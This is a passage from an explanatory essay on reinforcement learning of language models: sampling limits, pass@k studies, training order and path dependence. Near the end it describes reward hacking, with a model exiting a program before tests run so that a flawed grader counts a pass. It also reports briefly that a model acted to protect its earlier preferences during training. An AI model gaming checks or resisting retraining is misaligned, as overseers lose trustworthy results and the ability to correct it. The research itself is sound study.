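If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the rewards on that problem don't change the network. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model is therefore least likely to learn from the problems it most needs to learn from.

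An answer with probability 0.001 appears at least once among 16 samples with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.6 per cent. The delivery agent that almost never took route A had the same difficulty. Even when training could measure every payoff exactly, a rare option would improve slowly. Suppose a policy chooses between two options that pay 1.0 and 0.8, and takes the better one with probability p. In a softmax policy, each option has an adjustable score, and raising the score by a fixed amount multiplies the option's odds by a fixed factor. The average reward is 0.8 + 0.2p, and it rises with the better option's score at the rate

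0.2 × p × (1 − p)

This is 0.05 when p is 0.5 and 0.0002 when p is 0.001, so the push towards the better option is about 250 times weaker.

| Probability of the better option | Chance that it appears among 16 samples | Push towards it, compared with the push at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 100% | the same |
| 0.1 | 81% | 2.8 times weaker |
| 0.01 | 15% | 25 times weaker |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 250 times weaker |
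| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 2,500 times weaker |

If training follows this slope, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about nine tenths of the time needed to raise it from 0.001 to 0.5. GRPO helps somewhat because it gives a single success among 16 samples a weight of 3.87. In the two-option example, this reduces the 250-fold difference to about 125-fold, but GRPO can't help with an option that no sample contains.

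A trained model may be able to give answers that it never sampled during training. Cepheus stored separate numbers for every poker situation, but a neural network uses the same numbers for all problems, so reinforcing a solution to one problem also changes its answers to others. A model that gets better at 12-step calculations may get better at 16-step ones too. How far such improvements extend beyond the sampled answers is an empirical question on which researchers disagree.

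### The optimum under a penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to an earlier version of itself, partly so that it doesn't drift into strange text that happens to score well. This earlier version is the reference policy, π_ref. Training then aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where y is an answer sampled from the current policy π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref.

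To find the optimum, consider moving a little probability from answer b to answer a. Per unit of probability moved, reward rises by r(a) − r(b), and the penalty rises by β times the difference between log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) and log(π(b)/π_ref(b)). At the optimum, no such move can help, so the two changes must be equal for every pair of answers. This gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

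Suppose β is 0.1, one answer has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. The factor for the rewarded answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If its reference probability is 0.01, it gets a weight of 220 against 0.99 for everything else, and its new probability is 0.996. If its reference probability is one in a billion, the same factor raises it to only about 0.00002.

| Probability of the rewarded answer under the reference policy | Probability at the optimum |
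|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.957 |
| 1 in 22,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002 |

The formula implies that two models with quite different earlier training end up behaving alike if the difference in reward divided by β is much larger than the logarithm of the odds against the answer. A tenfold difference in starting probability, from 0.01 to 0.001, can then leave a gap of only four percentage points at the optimum. If the difference in reward divided by β is much smaller than that logarithm, the reference policy largely determines what the trained model does.

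Real training may not reach even this optimum. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a run that sampled 16 answers to the problem on each of 1,000 occasions would have an 85 per cent chance of never sampling it, although the optimum gives that answer a probability of 18 per cent.

### Whether the as-if assumption survives

A trained language model can still count as an optimiser, one that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Anyone who knows the rewards, β and π_ref can calculate the best policy. But while Friedman's economist did not need to know what a firm used to do, a modeller here cannot ignore the agent's origin, because π_ref is the output of all the model's previous training.

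The loss is smaller than it may seem, because the reference policy summarises all the training that came before it. Two models with the same reference policy, rewards and β have the same optimum, no matter what texts they learned from or in what order. A modeller can also measure the reference policy by sampling from it, much as the dung fly researchers measured the anatomy of living flies without reconstructing its evolution. But sampling gives good estimates only for fairly common answers. Although the modeller can use the network to compute the exact probability of one particular text, a problem may have too many correct solutions to list.

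Earlier training must also matter in some way besides the penalty. Without the penalty, β is zero, and the optimum puts all the probability on right answers, however unlikely they were at first. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained three base models, each with 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems without this penalty. Qwen 3 reached 84 per cent accuracy at best, while Llama 3.1 and Apertus stayed below 4 per cent with every method tried on them. Qwen 3 had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or word fragments), more than twice as many as either of the other two.

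Kazakov and Javat offer the link with the amount of pre-training as a hypothesis, because the three models also differ in design and in the kind of text they learned from. Their results give another reason for caution. When they doubled the number of independent directions in which training could change each part of the network, from 64 to 128, Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 4.7 per cent. A very low score can therefore come from unstable training as well as from a base model that lacks the ability.

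### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

Higher accuracy after reward training may mean that a model has gained new abilities or that it uses its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is right. To reduce noise, they sampled n answers, where n is at least k, counted the c right ones and calculated

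pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers chosen from the n are all wrong. If one answer in 128 is right, pass@1 is 1/128 and pass@64 is one half.

An invented example shows why the choice of k matters. Suppose a base model can solve 80 of 100 problems, each with a 5 per cent chance per attempt, and a trained model can solve 70 of them, each with a 60 per cent chance. On the first attempt, the trained model solves 42 per cent of the problems and the base model 4 per cent. At about 40 attempts, they solve the same share. With 128 attempts each, the base model solves 80 per cent and the trained model 70 per cent.

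Yue and colleagues found this crossover in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models solved more when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a smaller base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images.

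Lucky guesses could have produced some of the base models' late successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it had one for 5 of 6, excluding an ambiguous case. The crossover also appeared in coding, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

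They also tracked one model through a longer run on a set of competition-level problems called Omni-MATH:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

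Accuracy on the first attempt rose throughout, while the share of problems the model could solve at all slowly fell. The fall is small at first. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on new Omni-MATH problems, and all six did so on an easier set, MATH500. Their evidence that this training added little coverage is therefore stronger than their evidence that it always removes some. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the losses can occur on problems that a base model solves only occasionally. A model that has become more consistent may no longer use an unusual approach that used to work.

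Other evidence suggests that reward training can make a fairly small change to a model. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes training a base model to imitate the 4,096 answers that its reward-trained version sampled in the last step of reward training. Imitation alone recovered the final model's performance. With only 16 of those answers, the imitator's first-attempt score on MATH500 was within 3.3 percentage points of its score with all 4,096.

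Yue and colleagues explain the limit by contrasting language with Go and Atari games, where agents often start from scratch and improve without an obvious ceiling. There are far more possible texts than moves in these games, so a language model that started from scratch would almost never write a correct answer by chance. Its earlier training makes success possible, but also determines which approaches it tries. Text very different from what it normally produces is usually nonsense, and the checker gives it no reward. Learning from a stronger model avoids this limit, because the stronger model's solutions can contain steps the weaker one would not have tried. A model trained this way scored higher than its base model at every k they tested.

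The loss of coverage must depend on what the model sampled and how training responded to it, because the optimum with a reference policy does not explain it. The main runs in this comparison had no penalty for departing from the reference policy. When the researchers added one with β = 0.001, first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. At the optimum, a penalty that weak would hardly matter, since a right answer's odds would still grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰.

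*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every text some probability above zero, so "cannot solve" always means "does not solve within a given number of attempts". The paper also reports that a base model with 4 billion parameters, when trained on a different objective, solved every problem in the 2025 AIME set that either the base model or a GRPO-trained version solved, plus some that neither did. The set is small, so this is limited evidence, but it suggests that part of the limit on what trained models can solve comes from the usual training method rather than from the base model.

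### Choosing the earlier training

People outside a model's developer usually don't know exactly what the model saw in pre-training, so it is hard for them to tell whether a solution is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own small models, each with 100 million parameters, on generated arithmetic word problems. They could separately set the number of operations a problem required and the story around it, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also correct.

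In the first experiment, the researchers pre-trained the model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then used reward to train copies of it on problems of different lengths, and compared the copies' pass@128.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training raised first-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, which matches most of Yue and colleagues' results. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only sometimes, raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The base model had almost never solved the longest problems. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce gains as reliably. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence".

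The gains on the longest problems are direct evidence that a model can transfer what it learns from reward to problems where it would rarely have earned any. They also fit the sampling limit, since the model did earn rewards on the 11- to 14-operation problems. A second controlled study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), provides similar evidence. On the study's hardest problems, a trained model reliably found solutions within 16 attempts that its base model effectively did not find within 1,024. Retraining the model on its own correct answers helped faster at first, but the gains then levelled off.

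Zhang and colleagues next tested how much prior exposure to a new type of story a model needs. All the models were pre-trained on one type of story, in problems of 2 to 20 operations. Some were also pre-trained on a second type, but only in the simplest problems, with two operations. Reward training then used both types equally, at every length.

| Share of pre-training with the second type of story | Result of later reward training on that type |
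|---|---|
| 0% | Failed to transfer |
| 0.1% | Failed to transfer |
| 1% | Transferred, even to problems with 20 operations |

The models at 0 and 1 per cent had the same reward training, so someone who knew only the rewards would have expected them to behave the same way. A few simple examples in pre-training were enough for the model to start earning rewards, and reward training could then combine the simple steps into long, difficult solutions that did not have to appear in pre-training. The change occurs somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent, but the exact point is unknown, and the threshold may be quite different for a large model writing software than for a 100-million-parameter model doing arithmetic.

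Zhang and colleagues argue that their findings reconcile the two sides. They think Yue and colleagues saw no gain in coverage because they tested mathematics and programming that were already well represented in pre-training. This probably explains part of the disagreement. But the Omni-MATH model's coverage fell even though many of its training problems seem to have been at the edge of its competence. It solved only a tenth of them on the first attempt and two thirds within 256 attempts. Either natural problems have less in common with one another than generated ones, or the training procedure lost old solutions faster than it found new ones.

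### Supplying the missing solutions

Cai and colleagues accept that ordinary reward training often fails to extend what a model can solve, and propose a way around it. Before each round, they sample up to 256 answers per training problem to find the problems the model solves rarely or never. If the attempts are independent, 256 failures in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the model's chance of success is below about 1.2 per cent. They then pick between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the model can solve and have a teacher model write full solutions. The model first learns to imitate these solutions, then returns to reward training on problems matched to its current ability. They repeat this cycle three times.

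Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this procedure raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reward training lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with individual results ranging from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 18. Of the 538 cases that the starting models had failed to solve, 226 became solvable, but about 38 previously solvable cases no longer were, leaving 350 unsolved.

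This is a less direct reply to Yue and colleagues than it looks, since they had already found that learning from a stronger model extends coverage. The new claim is that a few dozen well-chosen solutions per round are enough to do this. The comparison doesn't fully establish that claim, because no group received the teacher's solutions without the reward training.

Some of the starting scores are also strangely low. One starting model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7 per cent on MATH500, compared with 34.5 per cent in the tests by Yue and colleagues. Different prompts might explain this. If the models lost marks for faults such as unfinished or badly formatted answers, part of the gain could come from correcting those faults rather than from new mathematical ability.

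### Larger models and tasks with tools

The developers of the most capable commercial models do not seem to have published such comparisons with their base models. The evidence at larger scale is mixed and comes mainly from open models trained for particular tasks.

*KARL* (2026) describes training GLM 4.5 Air, an open model with about 106 billion parameters, to search for information and answer questions. After three rounds of reward training, the model's best result in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. The paper takes this as evidence that training did more than make existing abilities more reliable, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that. In the invented example above, the trained model solves 59 per cent of problems in two attempts and the base model solves 45 per cent in sixteen, even though the base model can solve more problems given enough attempts.

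*AuXSpec* (2026) uses a larger budget. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do, then compared it with the version from just before reward training. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3 per cent of the problems and the earlier version 85.7 per cent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version missed, and missed one that the earlier version solved. This is the clearest exception to the crossover outside small controlled experiments. The gap did shrink from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, but this was partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve.

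Tasks with several steps may also give training more opportunities to find new approaches. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that could look up information as they worked. In one category of task, the trained agent was slightly worse than the base agent on the first attempt but led by 4 points when each had 64 attempts, the opposite of the usual crossover. Each lookup gives the agent text it did not write, which could lead it to approaches it would not have produced alone. Yue and colleagues had suggested that such interaction might help.

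Other studies still find the older pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical experience with reward training, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved in 64 attempts fell by about three. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reward training also helps models recall facts, but that the trained models' lead over the original models narrows as the number of attempts approaches 256. The paper concludes that training mostly brings out facts the model had already learned but rarely produced.

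The base model's performance is therefore a useful predictor of performance after reward training, even if it isn't a strict ceiling. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reward training to versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training. The versions with higher pass@k beforehand generally had higher pass@k afterwards. To run this test, a modeller needs the base model but not its pre-training data.

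### What action probabilities keep from the training interface

Training can also limit a language model in another way when it acts as an agent. A program often called a harness describes the situation to the model, lists the available actions and carries out the one it chooses. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) studied what a model retains from the harness it trained with. They used a 2-billion-parameter model and simple web tasks, such as clicking the right element on a page, which were small enough for them to calculate the optimal policy exactly.

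With a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the optimal odds between two actions a and b satisfy

β × log(π*(a) / π*(b)) = Q(a) − Q(b) + β × log(π_ref(a) / π_ref(b))

where Q is the long-term value of an action, including the costs of carrying it out through that harness. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can work out the left side but can't divide it between the two parts on the right. Suppose β is 0.1 and the agent chooses a over b nine times in ten. The left side is then 0.1 × log 9, or about 0.22. Perhaps the reference policy was indifferent and a is worth 0.22 more, or perhaps the two actions are equally valuable and the reference policy already chose a nine times in ten.

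These explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the task changed so that a and b were equally valuable, and the agent trained to the new optimum. An agent with an indifferent reference policy would choose each action half the time, while an agent whose reference policy favoured a would still choose it nine times in ten. A modeller who knows the reference policy can resolve this underdetermination by subtracting the policy's contribution, which leaves the difference in value. Including history in the model therefore helps here, whereas in CoinRun no recording of ordinary play could separate the two goals.

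The formula describes an optimal policy, so Mu and colleagues also tested how close real training came to it. They trained the model separately with each of six harnesses. Each time, its relative preferences between actions moved towards the calculated optimum, and the average squared error fell by 69 to 90 per cent. When they tested every trained model with every harness, the model trained with a given harness always came closest to that harness's optimum.

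In one harness, the model received each situation as a list of labelled fields, such as the instruction and the state of the page. The researchers then reversed the order of these fields without changing their contents, the available actions, the actions' effects or the rewards. They also held the reference policy fixed in the calculation, so the optimal choice in every situation stayed the same.

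| Presentation | Situations in which the model's preferred action changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 85.0% |
| Actions shown as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Different codes for the actions (range over three versions) | 25–30% | 57–68% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |

An optimiser model with the right objective, feasible set and even reference policy predicts no change in any row. A modeller could explain the failure within this model by assuming that the agent misreads the reversed page and acts on false beliefs. That may be a fair description, but neither the objective nor the task would have led the modeller to expect such beliefs, because the failure depended on the order in which the fields had appeared during training.

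Further training can remove much of this dependence. In another test, a new harness let the agent make two clicks in one decision. This slightly raised the best achievable result, but the trained agent did worse with it at first. After more training with the new harness, the agent did better than it ever had with the old one, and better than a copy given the same amount of extra training with the old one.

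Mu and colleagues examined nine such switches between harnesses, all of which initially hurt the agent's performance. The seven that raised the best achievable result all led to an improvement after further training, and the two that lowered it did not. For eight of the nine, the researchers had recorded a prediction of the gain beforehand, based on the new optimum and on how close a model trained with that harness had come to it. These predictions ranked the actual gains almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.17 for the agent's immediate loss after the switch. In this setting, the optimiser model was useful for predicting where more training would take the agent, but predicting its behaviour immediately after the switch required knowing its training history.

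## The same training in a different order

The most direct test of whether a modeller can ignore an agent's history is to train two copies of a model on the same material in different orders and compare how they behave. Both copies have the same objective, feasible set and amount of training, so an optimiser model predicts that they will behave the same way.

### Differences that last and differences that fade

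Path dependence is a lasting difference in behaviour between systems trained on the same material in a different order or from different starting points. If two copies differ when training stops but would converge with further training, the order has only delayed one of them. A modeller who wants to know where training eventually leads can ignore such a delay but has to account for path dependence.

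Suppose two copies of a learner estimate how often option A is right. Both see 100 examples in which A is right and 100 in which B is right, but one copy sees all the A examples first and the other sees all the B examples first. If they average everything they have seen, both end at 50 per cent. If they instead move their estimates a tenth of the way towards each new example, each ends up almost certain of whichever option it saw last, and their estimates differ by nearly 100 percentage points. Each further example that both copies see shrinks this gap by a tenth, so after 44 of them it is below one percentage point.

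A learner that stops trying an option after a bad start, like the sparrow that gives up on green sand, may never change its preference, however long it trains. A single comparison at the end of training can't distinguish this path dependence from a delay, so researchers have to train both copies further on the same material and see whether the gap closes.

### Identical examples in two blocks

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, tested the effect of training order. They used a language model to turn neuroscience papers into eight types of training example, such as definitions, critiques of a study's methods, and multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence. They first measured how training on each type changed a model's accuracy on the others. For example, training on definitions improved accuracy on multi-hop questions, while training on critiques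 reduced it.

They then did 99 training runs to study order. In most of these, they trained a model on a block of one type of example, then a block of another, and tested it on a third type. For each pair of types, they ran both orders with the same examples and number of steps. They had recorded in advance a prediction that accuracy would be higher when the more helpful type came last, by half the difference between the two types' measured effects.

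| Types of training example | Tested on | Gain when the more helpful type came last | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and critiques (1.7-billion-parameter model) | Multi-hop questions | +8.21 points | 7.1 to 9.3 |
| Definitions and critiques (4 billion) | Multi-hop questions | +9.55 | 6.9 to 12.2 |
| Definitions and critiques (8 billion) | Multi-hop questions | +9.62 | 2.2 to 17.1 |
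| Single-answer multiple choice and causal explanations (4 billion) | Definitions | +2.08 | −0.9 to 5.0 |
| Multi-hop questions and multiple-answer multiple choice (4 billion) | Causal explanations | −0.27 | −3.0 to 2.5 |
| Multi-hop questions and single-answer multiple choice (4 billion) | Causal explanations | −0.66 | −1.7 to 0.4 |
| Definitions and multiple-answer multiple choice (4 billion) | Causal explanations | −5.51 | −8.2 to −2.8 |

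For definitions and critiques, the effect was large, close to the prediction, and similar at all three model sizes. The usual training schedule probably made the effect smaller, because the step size in these runs fell towards zero during training. By a rough calculation, the second block received only about a fifth of the total step size. When Siboni and Rostami kept the step size constant for the 4-billion-parameter model, the effect rose from 9.55 to 15.12 points.

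The general prediction failed, holding for only one of the five pairs. The order made no clear difference for three, and for the fifth, definitions and multiple-answer questions, the model did better when the more helpful type came first. Another pair, which the researchers had included as a control before they knew its effects, also contradicted the prediction, by 4.1 points. So knowing which material helps was not enough to predict which order would work better.

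Siboni and Rostami did not train the two copies further, so the large effect could be temporary. The result with a constant step size suggests that the learner gives recent examples more weight, and the resulting gap might close quickly once both copies saw the same new examples. But the pairs for which the helpful type worked better first don't fit this explanation.

### Stages that do not commute

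Two operations commute if they give the same result in either order. Developers of language models usually combine several training methods, and Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, tested how training by reward interacts with two others. In supervised tuning, a student model imitates correct solutions written by a stronger teacher model. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, as in training by reward, but the teacher evaluates every word or word fragment. Each one receives the score

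log(π_teacher / π_student)

which is positive if the teacher would have been more likely to write it than the student was. Averaged over the student's answers, this score is minus the KL divergence between student and teacher, so distillation trains the student to write as the teacher would.

The main student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 14 billion. The student initially averaged 18.9 per cent over six mathematics tests and one science test, while the teacher averaged 42.1 per cent. Distillation alone raised the student's score to 29.2 per cent. With a short period of supervised tuning beforehand, the student reached 35.3 per cent. When it was instead trained by reward beforehand, it started distillation at 38.5 per cent but then fell to 28.4 per cent, about the same as the final score with distillation alone.

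Distillation moved the student towards the teacher in the sense that the divergence between them kept shrinking. The student's accuracy fell as this happened, even though a student that matched the teacher perfectly would have scored 42.1 per cent. Knowing the objective and its optimum was therefore not enough to predict accuracy at the point where training stopped.

Acikgoz and colleagues also put distillation before training by reward. The students trained in this order finished with scores between 38.5 and 43.1 per cent, at least ten points above the student trained in the opposite order. However, the researchers used one set of problems for whichever stage came first and another for the final stage, so reversing the order also changed the problems each method used. The result also doesn't show that the first stage had a lasting influence, because students with different final stages would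 end up different even if the final stage erased every effect of the first.

A better test for lasting influence keeps the last stage the same. The researchers gave two groups of students the same final stage of training by reward, one after distillation and the other after supervised tuning. Both groups started that stage at similar accuracy, with the supervised group slightly ahead. After 260 steps, the supervised group had reached 33.4 to 36.8 per cent, and every student in it was behind every student in the distillation group. The supervised group had stopped improving by about step 100, while the distillation group was still improving at the end. More training on the same problems had widened the gap, whereas a delay would have narrowed it, although a much longer run might still close it. The two groups had learned from different texts in the first stage, so the comparison shows that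 earlier training matters but not that its order does.

The teacher's training also affected the result. Training by reward raised the teacher's accuracy to about 57 per cent, and students that learned from various stages of this teacher peaked at 38.5 to 43.7 per cent, compared with 33.6 per cent for students of the original teacher. When the teacher instead imitated its own correct solutions, neither it nor its students improved much. An optimiser model can accommodate this easily because the teacher's answers define the student's objective. A modeller who can sample those answers doesn't need to know how the teacher learned to give them.

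*SWE-Ladder* (2026) describes a comparison that comes closer to changing only the order of training. A model learned three skills for repairing software: finding the fault, reproducing it and writing a patch. Every schedule used 70 rounds of training, and the number of rounds for each skill was the same across schedules.

| Order of training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Find, reproduce, patch | 16.4% |
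| Reproduce, find, patch | 12.6% |
| Patch, reproduce, find | 11.4% |
| All three at once | 12.4% |

The two best schedules both end with patching, yet their results differ by 3.8 percentage points, so the effect can't come only from what the model practised last. The best order is also the one a programmer would follow. Perhaps a model learns more from practising patches once it can find the fault, just as a base model has to produce some right answers before training by reward can improve it. All the schedules stopped after 70 rounds, so it is unclear whether the others would have caught up.

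### Why memory decides whether history persists

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied how long an environment keeps influencing an agent after the agent leaves. They trained small neural networks to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct in 144 situations. In most situations, a simulated human environment rewarded each choice some of the time, but in 60 of the 144 it never rewarded completing the task, and completing it there counted as a violation. A second environment, the sandbox, always rewarded completing the task.

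Each generation presented one situation at random, so over 20,000 generations a network encountered each one about 139 times. The most informative networks learned to predict which choice the environment would reward, and completed the task with the predicted probability. Some trained only on the newest example, while others used replay, which kept training them on examples from their whole history. Both kinds made the same number of updates per generation.

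Brennan and colleagues compared these networks with a simple learner that counts. In each situation, it completes the task with probability

(1 + number of times the task was rewarded) / (2 + number of encounters)

| Order of environments | Violations by the counting learner | Violations by the network with replay | Violations by the network without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 generations among humans, then the sandbox | 13% after 3,000 sandbox generations | 12% after 3,000 sandbox generations | Above 97% after about 500 sandbox generations |
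| 2,000 generations in the sandbox, then humans | About 10% after 20,000 human generations | About 10% after 20,000 human generations | Below 10% within about 30 human generations |

The counting formula explains the 10 per cent. Two thousand generations in the sandbox gave the learner about 14 encounters with each situation, all of which rewarded the task. After a further 139 encounters among humans, its probability of a violation was (1 + 14) / (2 + 14 + 139), or 9.7 per cent. Without the sandbox, it would have been 1/141, or 0.7 per cent. If the learner spent ten times as long among humans, the probability would fall to about 1.1 per cent. The sandbox therefore delays the fall in violations for a very long time, but doesn't create path dependence.

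The formula also gives the same answer if the 14 sandbox encounters come last, or if they are scattered among the others. A learner that remembers everything equally well is affected by what it experienced but not by the order. The behaviour of the network without replay depends almost entirely on the order, because its latest environment determines what it does. It recovered from the sandbox within 30 generations. It can have met at most 30 of the 144 situations in that time, so it must have applied what it learned in some situations to others. A modeller needs to know how much experience the network with replay had in each environment to predict what it will do, but can predict the network without replay from its latest environment alone, unless it has only just arrived there.

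Memory preserves whatever the training method has taught. Brennan and colleagues also trained networks to repeat their own rewarded actions instead of predicting which action would be rewarded. After training among humans, these networks always followed the rule in the 60 situations. Those with replay kept following it throughout the sandbox, while those without replay were completing the task every time once they had met each situation ten times.

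Even a learner with a perfect memory may break the rule long before its usual behaviour changes. After 100 encounters that reward the rule, the counting learner needs 100 sandbox encounters before it breaks the rule half the time. But early on, its chance of breaking the rule on the jth sandbox encounter is about j/100, so a first violation becomes more likely than not after 12 encounters. With 1,000 earlier encounters instead of 100, the learner takes ten times as long to start breaking the rule half the time, but a first violation becomes more likely than not after 37 encounters, only about three times as many. Earlier training can therefore be a poor guide to when an agent will first do something different, even if it predicts the agent's typical behaviour well.

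Ji and colleagues argue that language models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from a larger, earlier training set when further training disturbs what they learned from a smaller, later one. If so, training a model to behave well with a few thousand examples changes it less durably than its behaviour suggests, because pre-training used far more text.

The small networks give this idea only partial support. With replay, 139 encounters among humans outweighed 21 in the sandbox, as one would expect if the larger set of experiences determines behaviour. Without replay, three or four sandbox encounters were enough to reverse the effect of the 139, so the size of the earlier training set can't be the whole explanation. Developers, too, often train a model further without repeating its pre-training text. A very large network might still keep old patterns in its parameters that these small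 ones lost. The claim is also that a model tends to return to its old behaviour, which is more than being slow to change. A counting learner is slow to leave its old behaviour, but it moves back only if new examples reward that behaviour again. Researchers could test for a tendency to return by training a model on a large set, then on a small one that teaches the opposite, and finally on material that favours neither.

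Brennan and colleagues propose testing part of this by training a language model among humans and in a sandbox, in both orders, with and without replay. They also expect the sandbox to change the model more slowly if the model is penalised for departing from a reference policy trained among humans, since the penalty preserves the influence of earlier training without repeating its examples. A model's own behaviour could also limit the effect of later training, as researchers have seen a language model act in ways that protected its earlier preferences during such training.

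### Rewards that follow the answers and rewards that do not

When a model learns from its own answers, its training material is difficult to hold fixed, because any change in its history also changes what it writes. To deal with this, Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, adapted a 1960s experiment on dogs. One dog in each pair could end an electric shock by pressing a panel. The other was "yoked" to it, meaning that its own panel did nothing and its shocks stopped only when the first dog's did. Most yoked dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks, even when they could have done so by jumping over a low barrier.

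Schulz replaced each pair of dogs with two copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter language model. Each copy played a game in which it answered A or B twice. For one copy, the answer "B, then A" earned a reward nine times in ten, and any other answer earned a reward one time in ten. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards at the same moments, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new version of the game with different symbols.

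The copy whose rewards had followed its answers learned the new game faster in all eight pairs. On average, it improved by 4 percentage points more, measured as a share of the largest possible reward. But after 16 updates, both copies were close to the best possible result. An optimiser model would have correctly predicted where they ended up, and their history affected only how long they took to get there.

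The yoked copies learned the new game about as fast as copies that had received no rewards at all, so unlike the dogs, they did not seem to have suffered from their lack of control. The other copies had benefited, but this might have come from practice. They had answered "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 games, compared with 634 for the yoked copies. When Schulz trained further copies to imitate those answers without the rewards, they gained most of the same benefit.

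A second experiment removed the difference in what the copies practised by fixing all the answers in advance. In each update, both copies trained on the same eight answers in the same order. One copy was always rewarded for the two cases of "B, then A", and the other for two answers picked at random. The only difference was whether the rewards depended on the answers. The first copy again learned a new task faster, this time in all 16 pairs. Over the first eight updates, its probability of giving the correct answer rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points more than its partner's.

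The copies' behaviour before the new game did not always show which would learn it faster. In the first experiment, the new game had four versions, each with a different rewarded answer. In two of them, the copies whose rewards had followed their answers began slightly behind their partners but were about 10 and 12 percentage points ahead after four updates.

The difference was already present in the copies' parameters. Schulz used them to calculate how much each update would change a copy's answers, and then simulated the new training. The simulation predicted advantages of 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points across the four versions of the game, and the actual advantages were 3.3 to 5.4. When Schulz made both simulated copies respond identically to updates but kept their different starting answers, the advantage almost disappeared. Without any record of the copies' training, a modeller could therefore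 have predicted which would learn faster by examining their parameters, but not by only watching them play.

It is still unclear why rewards that depend on the model's answers have this effect. In the second experiment, they also pushed the model in the same direction at every update, while the random rewards pushed it in varying directions. Schulz leaves open whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect. The evidence also comes from two small models playing artificial games, and the rewarded answer was one that the model had learned to give before the experiment.

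## Language models that exploit their reward: one motive or many habits

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward by means its designers did not intend. For example, a language model asked to write a working program may write one that exits before the tests run, which a flawed grader records as a pass. This fits the optimiser model's prediction that training will find whatever scores best, but it shows only that training reached a high-scoring behaviour. As with the CoinRun agent, several explanations fit that behaviour. The language model may be pursuing reward itself or trying to look successful, or it may just have a habit of ending programs early. Each explanation predicts different behaviour outside the training tasks.

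### Whether reward becomes the goal

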